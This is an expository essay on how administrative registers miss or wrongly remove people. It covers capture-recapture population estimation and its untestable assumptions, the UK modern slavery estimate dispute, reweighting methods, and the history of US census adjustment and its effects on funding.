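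In August 2023 the state's chief minister told the legislature that the government had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions based on the database, and that 44,050 of the recipients, about 70%, had turned out to be eligible. He said officials had since corrected most of the errors and restored the payments.

Haryana's error rate is nine times Telangana's, but the two are not directly comparable because Haryana's covers pensions that the state had stopped, while Telangana's covers people who asked for a review. Even so, an error rate of 70% means that most of the people Haryana removed because of a disqualifying match should have stayed on the list.

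### Measuring wrongful removal

Dhuli Chand had a record and a pension. He needed someone to correct a false entry, and more outreach or a better population estimate would not have done that. Bismillah Bee needed someone to separate two men's records. A citizen without a tax return needs the Bureau to accept some other evidence, and a person who has never appeared in any file needs an agency to find her. A single count of "people missing from the register" would include all four, although only the last is missing because nobody recorded her.

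People who were removed are much easier to study than people who were never recorded, because the agency knows whom it removed and usually has an old address. It could draw a random sample of removals, send staff to visit each household, and publish the share that had been eligible all along. The sample should come from everyone removed, not just those who complain. With 1,000 completed visits and an error rate of 7.5%, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points.

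Staff will not be able to find some people. If they located 800 of the 1,000 and found that 60 had been wrongly removed, the rate among those located would be 7.5%. The true rate for the sample could be from 6%, if none of the other 200 were eligible, to 26%, if all of them were. An agency that published only the 7.5% would hide most of this uncertainty, which is greatest for people who move often.

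Judging a rule change requires both the share of removals that are wrong and the share of residents removed. In the invented town, switching from the any-file rule to the tax rule removes 120 people, of whom 100 are residents. So 83% of the removals are wrong, and the list loses 10% of the town's residents. If a rule removes many people who have left, it can cut off many residents even though only a small share of its removals are wrong.

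The agency should also visit a sample of the people it keeps. Otherwise it cannot tell how many ineligible people the stricter rule catches, and catching them is the main argument for the rule. The state would still have to judge how many ineligible households to tolerate to avoid taking food from one that qualifies. But at present, officials in Telangana and Haryana can point to the money saved, and their critics to individual cases, while neither side knows the error rate.

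The Census Bureau could run a similar test before 2030 without removing anyone. It could link interviews from its follow-up survey to tax files to estimate what share of confirmed residents have no tax record, what share have one at another address, and how these shares vary by state. The former directors ask for such tests, with published results on coverage, duplication and the distribution of people among places, before the government changes the rule.

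## Whether overlapping lists can reveal people on no list

In the invented town, the housing register and the outreach team's list together held 700 people, of whom 400 were on both, 200 only on the register and 100 only on the team's list. From these counts, capture-recapture estimated that another 50 residents were on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on the register made no difference to a resident's chance of meeting the team, and this must hold for the unlisted residents too. If it doesn't, the same counts are equally consistent with other numbers of unlisted residents.

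Let $\theta$ be the odds ratio between the two lists. Registered residents had odds of 400 to 200 of meeting the team. For unregistered residents the odds were 100 to $n_{00}$, the unknown number on neither list. Dividing the first odds by the second gives $\theta$, and rearranging gives

$$n_{00} = \theta \times \frac{200 \times 100}{400} = 50\,\theta.$$

| Odds ratio | People on neither list | Total population | Share on the register |
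|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent lists) | 50 | 750 | 80% |
| 3 | 150 | 850 | 71% |
| 10 | 500 | 1,200 | 50% |

To calculate the odds ratio, the agency would need to know how many people are on neither list, which is the number it is trying to find.

### Why more data do not help

A larger canvass would not settle how many people are on neither list. If ten identical towns pooled their lists, they would have 4,000 people on both, 2,000 only on the registers and 1,000 only on the teams' lists, and the number on neither list would be $500\,\theta$. Pooling reduces the error due to chance but leaves $\theta$ as uncertain as before.

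Let $N$ be the population and $p_0$ the chance that a resident is on no list. About $N(1-p_0)$ people then appear on at least one list. If 700 people appear, the population could be 750 with 7% on no list, or 1,200 with 42% on no list. The agency also knows how the 700 divide between the lists, but that describes only people on at least one list.

Estimating $p_0$ from those proportions requires assuming a rule that connects them, which statisticians call an identifying assumption. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models with different rules can fit the lists equally well but give arbitrarily different totals. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts prove that without such a rule no method can be relied on to approach the true total, however much data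 it has. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) tested four rules and found that the quality of the estimate depended heavily on whether the chosen rule was true.

Drug treatment and criminal justice files from the City of London recorded 177 users of opiates or crack cocaine in 2018–19. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) estimates a total of 345 if the two files are independent, with an interval from 250 to 564. When the model lets the files depend on each other, the interval runs from 177 to infinity.

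The objection is nearly as old as the method. Binette and Steorts recount that in the 1820s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up using it to estimate populations after a critic questioned its assumptions.

### What a third list changes

The usual defence is that analysts with three or more lists need not assume independence. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from a group that has used the method to estimate war deaths, accepts that dependence would spoil a two-list estimate but says that a third list lets analysts model it. (Multiple systems estimation is another name for capture-recapture with several lists.)

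The food bank's list improved the estimate for the invented town, raising it from 750 to 820. But the calculation assumed that the odds ratio between the register and the team's list, which was 2.4 among the food bank's clients, was also 2.4 among everyone else. Nobody can check this assumption, because "everyone else" includes the people on no list.

| Odds ratio among people not on the food bank's list | People on no list | Total |
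|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45 | 775 |
| 2.4 (same as among clients) | 90 | 820 |
| 4.8 | 180 | 910 |

With a third list, the untestable assumption concerns the three-way interaction, which is how much the association between the first two lists differs between people on and off the third, rather than that association itself. With a fourth list, it would concern a ratio of ratios of odds ratios. The statistician John Whitehead, in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption*, admits that the four-list version baffles him. He considers this a serious defect, because only people who know the subject could judge whether the assumption is reasonable, and statisticians cannot explain to them what it means.

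Four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999 show how much the choice of assumption can matter. Together they contain 4,400 people. Assuming no four-way interaction, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues estimate 16,941 deaths, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer to assume only that two of the lists are independent, those that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch compiled from separate interviews with refugees. These two lists have 108 people in common, and the Bar Association's has another 1,420 and Human Rights Watch's another 577. This gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

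The simpler assumption is probably better, because readers can judge it from how the two organisations worked. Survey evidence also slightly favours it. One earlier study put the toll between 5,800 and 10,200, which excludes the higher estimate. Another put it between 5,500 and 18,300, which allows both estimates.

### Which way each failure pushes the estimate

Binette and Steorts derive a formula for the error in large samples. For two lists that an analyst wrongly treats as independent, it is

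$$\frac{\hat{N}-N}{N} = p_0\left(\frac{1}{\theta}-1\right).$$

The estimate is too low when $\theta$ is above 1 and too high when it is below 1, and the error grows with the share of people on no list. In the invented town, the estimate of 750 is 12% too low if $\theta$ is 3 and 38% too low if $\theta$ is 10.

**Positive dependence** makes the estimate too low. A resident who speaks the local language and wants help may both register and talk to the outreach team, while one who fears officials does neither. The lists then overlap more than independent ones would, so the register looks more complete than it is. Census statisticians call the resulting shortfall correlation bias. The estimate can also be too high, for example if registered people get rooms and the team then meets fewer of them on the street.

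**Referral between agencies** also usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose the team sends 40 of the 100 unregistered people it meets to the housing office, which registers them before anyone compares the lists. The overlap rises to 440 and the register to 640, so the estimate falls from 750 to 727. If the team referred all 100, the estimate would fall to 700, as if everyone in the town were on at least one list. But if one agency takes over a case and the other never records it, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

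**Unequal chances of being recorded** can bias the estimate even when neither list influences the other. Binette and Steorts give an example in which the average person has an 11% chance of being on each of two lists, but some people's chances are much higher than others'. In a population of 9,000, each list would hold about 1,000 people, and 200 would be on both because the same easily found people tend to appear on each. The formula gives 5,000, little more than half the true number.

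With two lists, differences of this kind always push the estimate down. With three or more, the estimate can be too low or too high. In the family of examples that Binette and Steorts study, the estimate from three lists is too low when the average chance of being listed is below a half and too high when that chance is above a half. When three quarters of the population is on no list, even fairly mild differences between people can halve the estimate. Adding a third list helps considerably in these examples, but adding three more makes almost no further difference.

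**Linkage errors** have a predictable effect with two lists, since missed links make the estimated total too high and false links make it too low. *The impact of linkage errors and erroneous captures* (Gerritse, Bakker and van der Heijden, 2017) examines these errors with two and three registers. With three lists, the direction depends on the counts. If the invented town failed to link ten food bank clients to their entries on both other lists, the estimated number of people on no list would rise from 90 to about 105. The same mistake with ten social media entries in the Gaza data would lower the estimate of unlisted deaths by about 1,700.

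**Movement in and out** makes the estimate too high for any single date. Suppose a tenth of the town's 750 residents leave after the register closes, and as many newcomers arrive before the canvass. The team still meets 500 people, but only 360 of them are on the register, so the estimate rises to 833. The town never had more than 750 residents at a time. If people had only left, the formula would have given the right total for the date of the register, and if they had only arrived, for the date of the canvass.

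Lists that record departures, such as death certificates or emigration files, also tend to make the population estimate too high. Suppose that 1,000 people are homeless in January, that 200 of them leave town at a steady rate during the year, and that an exit list records each person who leaves. An outreach team records 63% of those who stay but only 36% of those who leave, because it has less time to meet them.

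| | On the exit list | Not on the exit list |
|---|---|---|
| Met the team | 71 | 506 |
| Did not meet the team | 129 | 294 |

The two-list formula puts the number on neither list at about 920 instead of 294.

Schaller and colleagues deal with this by modelling the order in which people join lists. In the model, a person's state is the set of lists they have appeared on so far. Everyone starts on no list and moves between states by joining lists one at a time, at rates the model estimates. Once someone joins the exit list, they can't join any others.

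In simulations with four lists, the standard log-linear method strongly tended to overestimate the population. Choosing the model with the best Akaike score did not correct this. The new model's estimates varied least and were sometimes slightly low. Forcing the log-linear model to include a link between the exit list and each other list also worked fairly well.

They then reanalysed five lists, one of them from death certificates, that together contain 642 people who had a first stroke in north-west England in 1994–95. The new model estimates a total of 777 to 816 strokes, depending on how the researchers chose its terms, and the log-linear models estimate 997 to 1,016. That implies about 135 to 175 unrecorded strokes under the new model and about 355 to 375 under the log-linear ones. Forcing the links did not lower the log-linear estimate this time. Most of the intervals overlap, and nobody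 knows the true number. Death lists can also have the opposite effect, since the most seriously ill patients are more likely both to be in hospital and to die.

### People with no chance of being listed

Suppose another 100 people live in the town, and none of them could have appeared on either list. They have no papers, so the housing office does not register them, and they sleep on a farm that the team does not visit. The counts are still 400, 200 and 100, and the estimate is still 750, but the town has 850 residents.

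This is the second row of the first table. From the lists alone, the agency cannot tell whether the lists are independent and 100 people are unreachable, or whether everyone is reachable and the odds ratio is 3. Adding the food bank's list does not help if the food bank also asks for papers. All seven counted cells stay the same, and the three-list estimate stays at 820.

Capture-recapture estimates, at best, the number of people who could have appeared on at least one of the lists. Having a very small chance of being listed differs little in practice from having none. In the two-list examples of Binette and Steorts, as more people's chances of being listed approach zero, the estimate eventually misses nearly the whole population.

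### The dispute over modern slavery

In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated for the British government that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The figure was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Most later work uses a five-list version of the data, which came from police forces, local authorities, other government bodies, charities and the public. The five lists contained 2,744 people, only 221 of whom were on more than one list.

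*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) makes two main criticisms of the published analysis. First, the model kept only the six of ten possible links between pairs of lists that passed a significance test, but the interval was calculated as if those six had been fixed in advance. Second, the model left out every interaction among three or more lists.

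| Links between lists in the model | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, chosen by significance tests (as published) | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Nine pairs and two sets of three, chosen by dropping unhelpful terms | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

Whitehead and colleagues also simulated 10,000 data sets with 8,432 undetected victims and no three-way interactions. The published procedure gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including all ten pairs gave an average of 8,807, and the intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time. When they simulated data with three-way interactions and only 648 undetected victims, the published procedure gave an average of 12,782, and none of its intervals contained the true number. This second simulation is weaker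 evidence, because the 648 came from a model whose own interval ran from 7 to 61,629.

Silverman had already reported in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a few of the models he could have used give noticeably different totals, and that a different fitting method could have picked one of them. He proposed a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the links, and found it stable on his examples. Whitehead and colleagues reply that this method rules out three-way interactions from the start, so no data could change that assumption.

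Vincent, Bales and colleagues, who had produced such estimates, defended the approach in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020), a letter to the same journal. According to the critics' rejoinder, *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020), the letter argued that the method is widely accepted and that the criticism would disqualify statistical modelling in general. It also objected that the simulations should have set the four omitted links to zero.

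The rejoinder argues that a sound procedure should work whatever the truth about those links. It also cites a simulation by Chan, Silverman and Vincent in which uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 61.4% of the time. Two of those three researchers are on the other side of the dispute, so the criticism of the narrow intervals seems sound. The problem may be fixable, since Silverman later used a bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data, and the interval widened only to 9,300 to 14,300.

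There is no such repair for the missing three-way interactions. The model that gives 5,552 fits the data more closely than the published one but has more terms. It does better on Akaike's criterion and worse on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra terms more heavily. Statisticians could defend either model, even though one gives a total about half the other's.

Binette and Steorts found that the published approach was also sensitive to the choice of significance threshold. A later version of it gave an interval of about 10,000 to 15,000 with a threshold of 0.02, but a very slightly stricter threshold extended the interval to 30,000.

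Binette and Steorts also compared such estimates with known totals. For example, the British local authorities' list contains 94 people, 40 of whom also appear on other lists. They hid the total and used the overlaps among those 40 to estimate it. They did the same with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, 11 in all, and left one list with no overlaps out of the averages. The best of four methods gave totals that were typically about 16% too low, and its intervals contained the true total 90% of the time. The worst gave totals about 40% too low, and its intervals contained the true total 60% of the time.

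Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but even the best method's typical error on a single list was close to a factor of two. The test was also easier than the real task in an important respect. Everyone in it had come to some agency's attention, so it cannot show how the method performs on victims whom no agency would record.

In March 2020 Britain's Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the estimate, citing changes in the data sources, the dependence on administrative records and problems with the statistical model. By contrast, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) calls multiple systems estimation the cheapest and least biased method for the country as a whole. The review came from the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman worked when he wrote his 2019 paper. The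 review lists the method's assumptions and says that routine referrals can make the estimate too low, but it does not resolve the problem of three-way interactions.

The method also currently faces a practical obstacle, because since 2019 the Home Office has merged multiple referrals of the same person into one record without keeping all the sources. This erases the overlaps the method needs, and the review recommends that the Home Office stop doing it.

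### Lower bounds, ranges and better lists

An agency that cannot justify a single figure may still be able to justify a minimum. If it has good reason to think its two lists are positively dependent, the independence estimate of 750 is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The bound still holds if some people are unreachable, since they only make the true number larger, but missed links, turnover and exit lists can invalidate it by pushing the estimate up. A lower bound is enough to show that a register is incomplete and to argue for a larger budget, but not to determine how much larger the budget should be.

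A sensitivity range adds an upper limit. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes a method in which researchers set limits on the odds ratio between pairs of lists and calculate all the population sizes consistent with them. If the agency is confident that the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, the range for the town is 750 to 850 residents, before allowing for chance. For Kosovo, raising the odds ratio between the two interview lists from 1 to about 1.4 lifts the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942, and reaching the rival figure of nearly 17,000 would take a ratio of about 2. Readers can then see how much dependence they would have to accept to believe each figure. Researchers still have to set the limits by judgement, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that with more than three lists it is hard even to say which direction of dependence is plausible.

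With covariates such as age or district, the lists need to be independent only among people with the same recorded characteristics, as *drpop* (2021) explains. Unrecorded differences still cause errors, but adding covariates can change an estimate a great deal. One analysis of Dutch trafficking data put the number of victims in 2014 at 17,812 (interval 14,026 to 23,874). A later one, which added age, gender, type of exploitation and more years of data, gave 7,840 (interval 7,040 to 8,450). Whitehead and colleagues observe that at least one estimate must be seriously misleading. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) combines covariates with limits on the remaining dependence, which is more candid than assuming that the covariates have removed it all.

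Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate whenever nobody can justify an identifying assumption, and Whitehead thinks this will often be the most reasonable conclusion for hidden human populations. He and his colleagues suggest tracking the number of recorded victims instead, but that number also depends on how well victims are detected. Referrals of potential victims in the UK rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024, and the Commissioner's review says this could mean more victims, better detection or both.

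None of these methods brings in new people. A list gathered in a completely different way can, as long as everyone has some chance of appearing on it, including people who could not appear on the other lists. Suppose the town has 850 residents, of whom 700 are on at least one of the first two lists and 100 could never appear on either. A survey that is equally likely to reach every resident interviews 85 people and finds that 70 are on at least one of those lists. Dividing 700 by 70/85 gives 850, the correct total. With so few interviews, the margin of error is about 80 people either way, and it would be wider for a respondent-driven survey.

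A new list must not exclude people who are already on the others. According to the Commissioner's review, some British local authorities keep lists of potential victims who refused to enter the national referral system. Few of these people are likely to be on any other list, so including the local authority lists in the overlap calculation would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The review proposes adding these people to the known victims instead.

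Who runs the survey also matters. Whitehead and colleagues note that some potential victims refuse referral because they do not trust the authorities. A survey by the same authorities would probably miss them again, but one run by an organisation they trust might reach them.

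## Whether a corrected count helps the people it adds

A survey can show that a register misses a fifth of a district's residents without identifying them. An agency can use the corrected count in a budget formula, but it can only give a room or a food parcel to someone it can name or who comes in person.

Districts A and B share 133 places in a support programme. A has 98 people in need on its register and 8 missing from it. B has 80 on its register and another 80 missing. B gets 60 places when the agency divides them by recorded need, and 80 when it divides them by the corrected totals.

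### Who gets the extra places

If staff fill B's places from its register, the 80 recorded people in need take all of them, and the 80 unrecorded people, who were the reason for the correction, still get none. The correction only moves 20 places from recorded people in A to recorded people in B. Everyone on B's register who needs a place now gets one, compared with 54% in A.

The agency could instead reserve places for people who are not on a register. If B reserved 40 of its 80 places and A reserved 4 of its 53, half the people in need in each district would get help, whether or not they had a record. The table shows what happens in B under different rules.

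| How B fills its places | Recorded people helped | Unrecorded people helped |
|---|---|---|
| 60 places, all from the register | 60 | 0 |
| 80 places, all from the register | 80 | 0 |
| 60 places, half of them reserved | 30 | 30 |
| 80 places, half of them reserved | 40 | 40 |
| A clinic with room for 80, open to anyone | 53 | 27 |

Correcting the total and changing nothing else helps no unrecorded people. Reserving half of the original 60 places for them helps 30, but only if someone finds them. If outreach workers find only 25 people for 40 reserved places, the other 15 places stay empty or go back to people on the register. Reserving places also takes help away from recorded people who need it just as much.

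The last row assumes that the money pays for a shared service and that unrecorded people are half as likely to use it as recorded people. With the original budget, the clinic would have room for 60 patients and see 20 unrecorded people, so the correction helps some of the people it adds. If the clinic asked for an identity card, it might see none of them, but people can benefit from street lighting without one.

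A corrected total can also help when it exceeds the recorded need. If the agency had 200 places to divide between the districts, B's fair share would be 120, but the people on its register could fill only 80. The agency would then have 40 places left and a reason to look for people missing from the register.

### Letting recorded people stand for missing ones

Statisticians often correct a total by reweighting the records they have. Each recorded person counts as 1 divided by their chance of being recorded, $p_i$:

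$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $R$ is the register and $y_i$ is the quantity to add up. In a headcount, $y_i$ is 1 for everyone, and in a count of need it is 1 for people in need and 0 for the rest.

With 80% coverage, each record in B has a weight of 1.25, so the 800 recorded residents stand for 1,000, the correct total. But the 80 recorded people in need stand for only 100, when there are 160. Reweighting both districts this way would restore only about a third of B's 20 missing places. The weights assume that recorded and unrecorded residents are equally likely to be in need, which is false in B.

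Dividing people into groups can fix this. Suppose B's residents differ in how often they move.

| | Residents | On record | Weight | In need and on record | Estimated number in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 750 | 700 | 1.07 | 28 | 30 |
| Move often | 250 | 100 | 2.5 | 52 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 80 | 160 |

The estimate is now right because, within each group, recorded and unrecorded people are equally likely to be in need. An agency can rarely check whether this is true, since it has no data on unrecorded people. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* explains why census statisticians make a similar assumption. A person has at most two chances to be found, once in the census and once in the follow-up survey, so analysts have to use groups of similar people to estimate the chance of being missed.

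In New Zealand, *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (2022) estimates that census responses missed 10.9% of the population. Correcting a file of four million responses would add about 490,000 people. Among young Māori and Pacific men, the responses missed up to 35%, so each response in those groups would stand for about 1.5 people. The official census file uses administrative records to fill part of this gap.

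Reweighting fails for people with no chance of being recorded, because no record can be weighted to represent them. It is also prone to error when the chance is very small. If a register covers 1% of a group, each record stands for 100 people, so one wrong entry adds 100 residents who do not exist.

Even good weights do not add anyone to a ranked list. A recorded man with a weight of 2.5 still takes only one place, and his unrecorded neighbours are still missing from the list.

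### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also change how the model learns. Ordinary training favours large groups. Training for the worst-off group instead minimises the error of whichever group the model predicts worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $n_g$ is the number of records in group $g$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is.

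Suppose a model's predictions of nights spent homeless are wrong by an average of 2 nights for B's 700 recorded settled residents and 6 nights for its 100 recorded movers. The overall average error is 2.5 nights. The model chosen under the new method might instead have an average error of 3 nights for settled residents and 4 for movers. That raises the overall average to about 3.1 nights but makes the predictions for movers more accurate.

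The method could help an unrecorded mover if she later registered, because her score would be more accurate. However, "worst-off" means worst predicted, not poorest, and a more accurate score can be a lower one. The method also measures each group's error only on its recorded members, so a group with no records gains nothing. In other groups, the model may still predict badly for newly registered people if they differ from those already recorded.

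### The dispute over adjusting the US census

The United States has argued for decades about whether to reweight its census. Under the usual proposal, described in the National Academies' *Coverage Evaluation*, the Census Bureau would divide each population group's estimated true size by its census count, then multiply the group's count in every block by that ratio. For example, according to the final estimates for 2000, the census had a net undercount of 3.06% for Black renters and a net overcount of 1.46% for White homeowners. A hundred Black renters in the census would therefore count as about 103, and a hundred White homeowners as about 99.

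The first major dispute was over the 1990 census. In 1987 the secretary of commerce cancelled a large follow-up survey that could have supported an adjustment to the count. New York and other governments sued, and won a settlement that required a smaller survey and a new decision on whether to adjust. The survey initially found a net undercount of 2.1%. A Census Bureau committee voted seven to two for adjustment and the Bureau's director agreed, but the secretary's outside advisers split four to four. In July 1991 the secretary decided against adjustment.

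Later that year the Bureau found that a computer error had inflated the survey's estimate of the undercount, which it eventually revised to 1.6%. In December 1992 the director also decided not to adjust the annual population estimates, although the Bureau used adjusted national figures to correct major household surveys. The Supreme Court let the unadjusted census stand in 1996.

For the 2000 census, the Bureau planned to interview about 750,000 households and correct the count before the government divided House seats among the states. In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked this plan because the Census Act prohibits sampling for that purpose. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration" also prohibits it. For other purposes, the Act requires the government to use sampling where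 the government considers it feasible, so adjusted figures could still be used to divide money.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Evans* (2002) concerned a different way of adding people. When the Bureau lacked information about a home, it filled the gap with details from a nearby one, a method called hot-deck imputation that could add people nobody had identified. According to the Court's summary of the case, this raised North Carolina's population by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%, enough to give North Carolina a House seat that Utah would otherwise have had. The Court allowed the method, holding that it violated neither the ban on sampling nor the Constitution.

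The Census Bureau still hoped to adjust the 2000 figures for drawing electoral districts and allocating funds. Its new follow-up survey suggested a net undercount of 1.15%, or 3.3 million people, but demographic analysis initially suggested an overcount of 0.65%. In March 2001 a Bureau committee found considerable evidence for adjustment, but it recommended the unadjusted figures because it could not conclude that adjusted ones would be more accurate for drawing districts.

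By October, the Census Bureau's *Report of the Executive Steering Committee for Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation Policy* (2001) had found that the survey failed to detect many duplicate and other wrong entries, and overstated the net undercount by at least 3 million. Adjusting the count in March would therefore have added mostly people who did not exist. The Bureau decided to use unadjusted data for other purposes too.

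The Census Bureau then revised the survey's results and estimated a net overcount of about 0.5%. In 2003 it again declined to adjust the annual estimates. Its *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* calls the revision a dramatic improvement but gives three reasons for caution: doubts about the allowance for people whom both the census and the survey tend to miss, possible errors in applying group averages to small areas, and a conflict with demographic analysis over the count of children.

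### Whether adjustment would have made the count more accurate

Supporters of adjustment point out that the errors are systematic. A National Academies panel argued that uneven coverage affects political representation and funding, and that adjustment should aim to make coverage more even across places.

The Bureau's own analysis gave them some support. Mulry and ZuWallack (2002), in *Confidence Intervals and Loss Functions*, compared the census with the revised estimates using

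$$L = \sum_a \frac{E(\hat{N}_a - N_a)^2}{C_a},$$

where $N_a$ is the true population of area $a$, $\hat{N}_a$ is the figure under test and $C_a$ is the census count. A smaller $L$ means a more accurate set of figures. The adjusted figures did better in every comparison except one, the population counts of places with at least 100,000 people. Most of the error there came from the nine largest cities.

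Nobody knew the true populations, so the comparison relied on estimates of the survey's remaining errors. It also treated the allowance for people missed by both the census and the survey as exact, and that allowance was the main subject of the dispute.

The statisticians David Freedman and Kenneth Wachter were leading critics of adjustment. Wachter had been an expert witness in litigation since 1980, sat on the advisory panel on the 1990 census and was a consultant to the secretary on the 2000 census. In *The future of census coverage surveys*, Wachter (2008) estimates how many people were in neither the census nor the survey's estimate of those the census had missed. He starts with the survey's estimate of the undercount, removes known processing errors, and compares the result with demographic analysis.

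| Millions of people | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Net undercount according to the survey | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Correction for processing errors | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| Corrected survey figure | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| People in neither the census nor the survey's estimate | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Net undercount according to demographic analysis | 4.7 | 0.3 |

The fourth row is whatever number makes the others add up, so it includes any error in demographic analysis. For 2000, the two demographic estimates that the Bureau considered in March 2001 would put that number anywhere from 0.4 to 3.1 million.

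Still, if these people number in the millions, statisticians need to know where they live to adjust the count correctly, and neither source can show that. In 1990 they included about 5.6% of Black men and 1.2% of other men. The survey showed surprisingly low undercounts in Northeastern and Midwestern states with large cities and many Black residents. Wachter suspects that many of the missing people lived there, though he calls the evidence suggestive at best. If he is right, adjustment could have lowered some of these states' shares of the population when it should have raised them. He concludes that coverage surveys can be used to compare broad groups but are "useless for measuring spatial differences in coverage".

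### Errors in small areas

Applying one correction factor everywhere assumes that the census misses the same share of a group in every place. Census statisticians call this the synthetic assumption. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 renters, and the census counts all of them in the first town and 900 in the second. The correction factor for renters is 2,000 / 1,900, or 1.053, and the adjusted counts are 1,053 and 947.

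The total is now right, but the first town's count, which was correct, is now 53 too high, and the second town's is still 53 too low. Since both counts rose by the same percentage, the second town's share of any money that depends on them has not changed. This kind of adjustment moves money only between places with different mixes of groups.

Freedman and Wachter (1994), in *Heterogeneity and Census Adjustment for the Intercensal Base*, found large differences between places within the Bureau's groups. Wachter and Freedman (2000), in *Measuring Local Heterogeneity with 1990 U.S. Census Data*, used data on 204,394 census blocks to study areas of roughly 10,000 people. Follow-up surveys are too small to measure the undercount in such areas, so they instead used four signs that people had been hard to count. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

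| Share of people who | Between areas, within a group | Between groups | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived in multi-unit buildings | 22.3 | 23.7 | 2.6 to 6.1 |
| Did not post back the form | 10.7 | 12.0 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| Had some details imputed | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Had their whole record imputed | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

On the first three measures, people in the same group differed about as much from one area to another as the groups differed from each other. On the fourth they differed about three times as much. If an analyst gives every area the same estimated rate $\hat{R}$, the average squared error is

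$$\sigma^2 + (\bar{R} - \hat{R})^2,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the true average rate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the areas' true rates around it. A larger survey can shrink the second term but not the first. Wachter and Freedman also doubt that dividing people into more groups would help much. Their evidence is indirect, however, because the undercount itself may vary less between areas than these four signs do.

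The unadjusted census has local errors too, so a large spread between areas does not prove that it is better. The size of the original error matters too. Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1993) argued that adjustment might be accurate enough to correct a large undercount but could easily make the data worse when the undercount is small. The national undercount was between 1% and 2% in 1990, whereas B's register misses 20% of residents. An agency with a register like B's therefore has a stronger case for correcting its totals than the Bureau had, even if it cannot trust the corrected figure for each neighbourhood.

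### How much money moves

A correction changes a place's share of a fixed budget only if its undercount rate differs from the average. If the census missed 5% of people everywhere, correcting it would not change how the money is divided. PRB's *Why Not Adjust the U.S. Census?* (2008) reports Wachter's point that even a city with many uncounted residents gains a larger share only if its undercount is much greater than that of other areas.

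The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calculated in *Formula Grants* (1999) that adjusting the 1990 census would have moved $449 million between states, or about 0.3% of the $147 billion in 15 programmes.

GAO's *Federal Assistance* (2006) recalculated grants using the original survey estimates for 2000, which the Census Bureau had already rejected. About $368 million in Medicaid money, or 0.23% of the program's $159.7 billion, would have shifted among states. For a much smaller social services grant, which the government divides in proportion to population, the shift would have been $4.2 million, or 0.25%. Nevada would have received 1.47% more Medicaid money and Wisconsin 1.46% less. GAO considered the adjusted counts unreliable and meant these results only to show how sensitive the formulas are.

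Medicaid responds to the count indirectly. The federal government pays a share of each state's costs, under a formula that gives poorer states more:

$$\text{federal share} = 1 - 0.45\left(\frac{\text{state income per head}}{\text{national income per head}}\right)^2,$$

with a minimum of 50% for the states. As Reamer (2017), in *Medical Assistance Program (Medicaid)*, explains, an undercount makes income per head look higher and so lowers the federal share. If a state with average income has a 2% undercount, its share falls from 55% to about 53.1%. On Medicaid spending of $10 billion, that costs the state about $186 million. A rich state already at the 50% minimum would lose nothing.

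The news site State of Reform reports an Urban Institute estimate that the 2020 census had a net undercount of 1.28% in Texas, or 377,187 people, and that the state would have received $247 million more in Medicaid funding with an accurate count. That is about $655 for each person missed. State of Reform says the $247 million covers a decade, but also that it is about 1% of what Texas expects to receive. That implies a total of about $25 billion, which looks more like one year's funding than ten.

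Advocates of correction now focus on the annual population estimates, which start from the census and update it for births, deaths and migration. Plyer and Brumfield (2024), in *Increased Accuracy in Population Estimates is Critical for Distributing Federal Funds*, say these estimates guide the distribution of more than $2 trillion in federal funds a year. They want the Bureau to add people whom the census missed but who appear in birth, school or benefit records. This avoids part of Wachter's objection, because such records usually show where a person lives, but it doesn't help places whose missing residents are absent from those records too.

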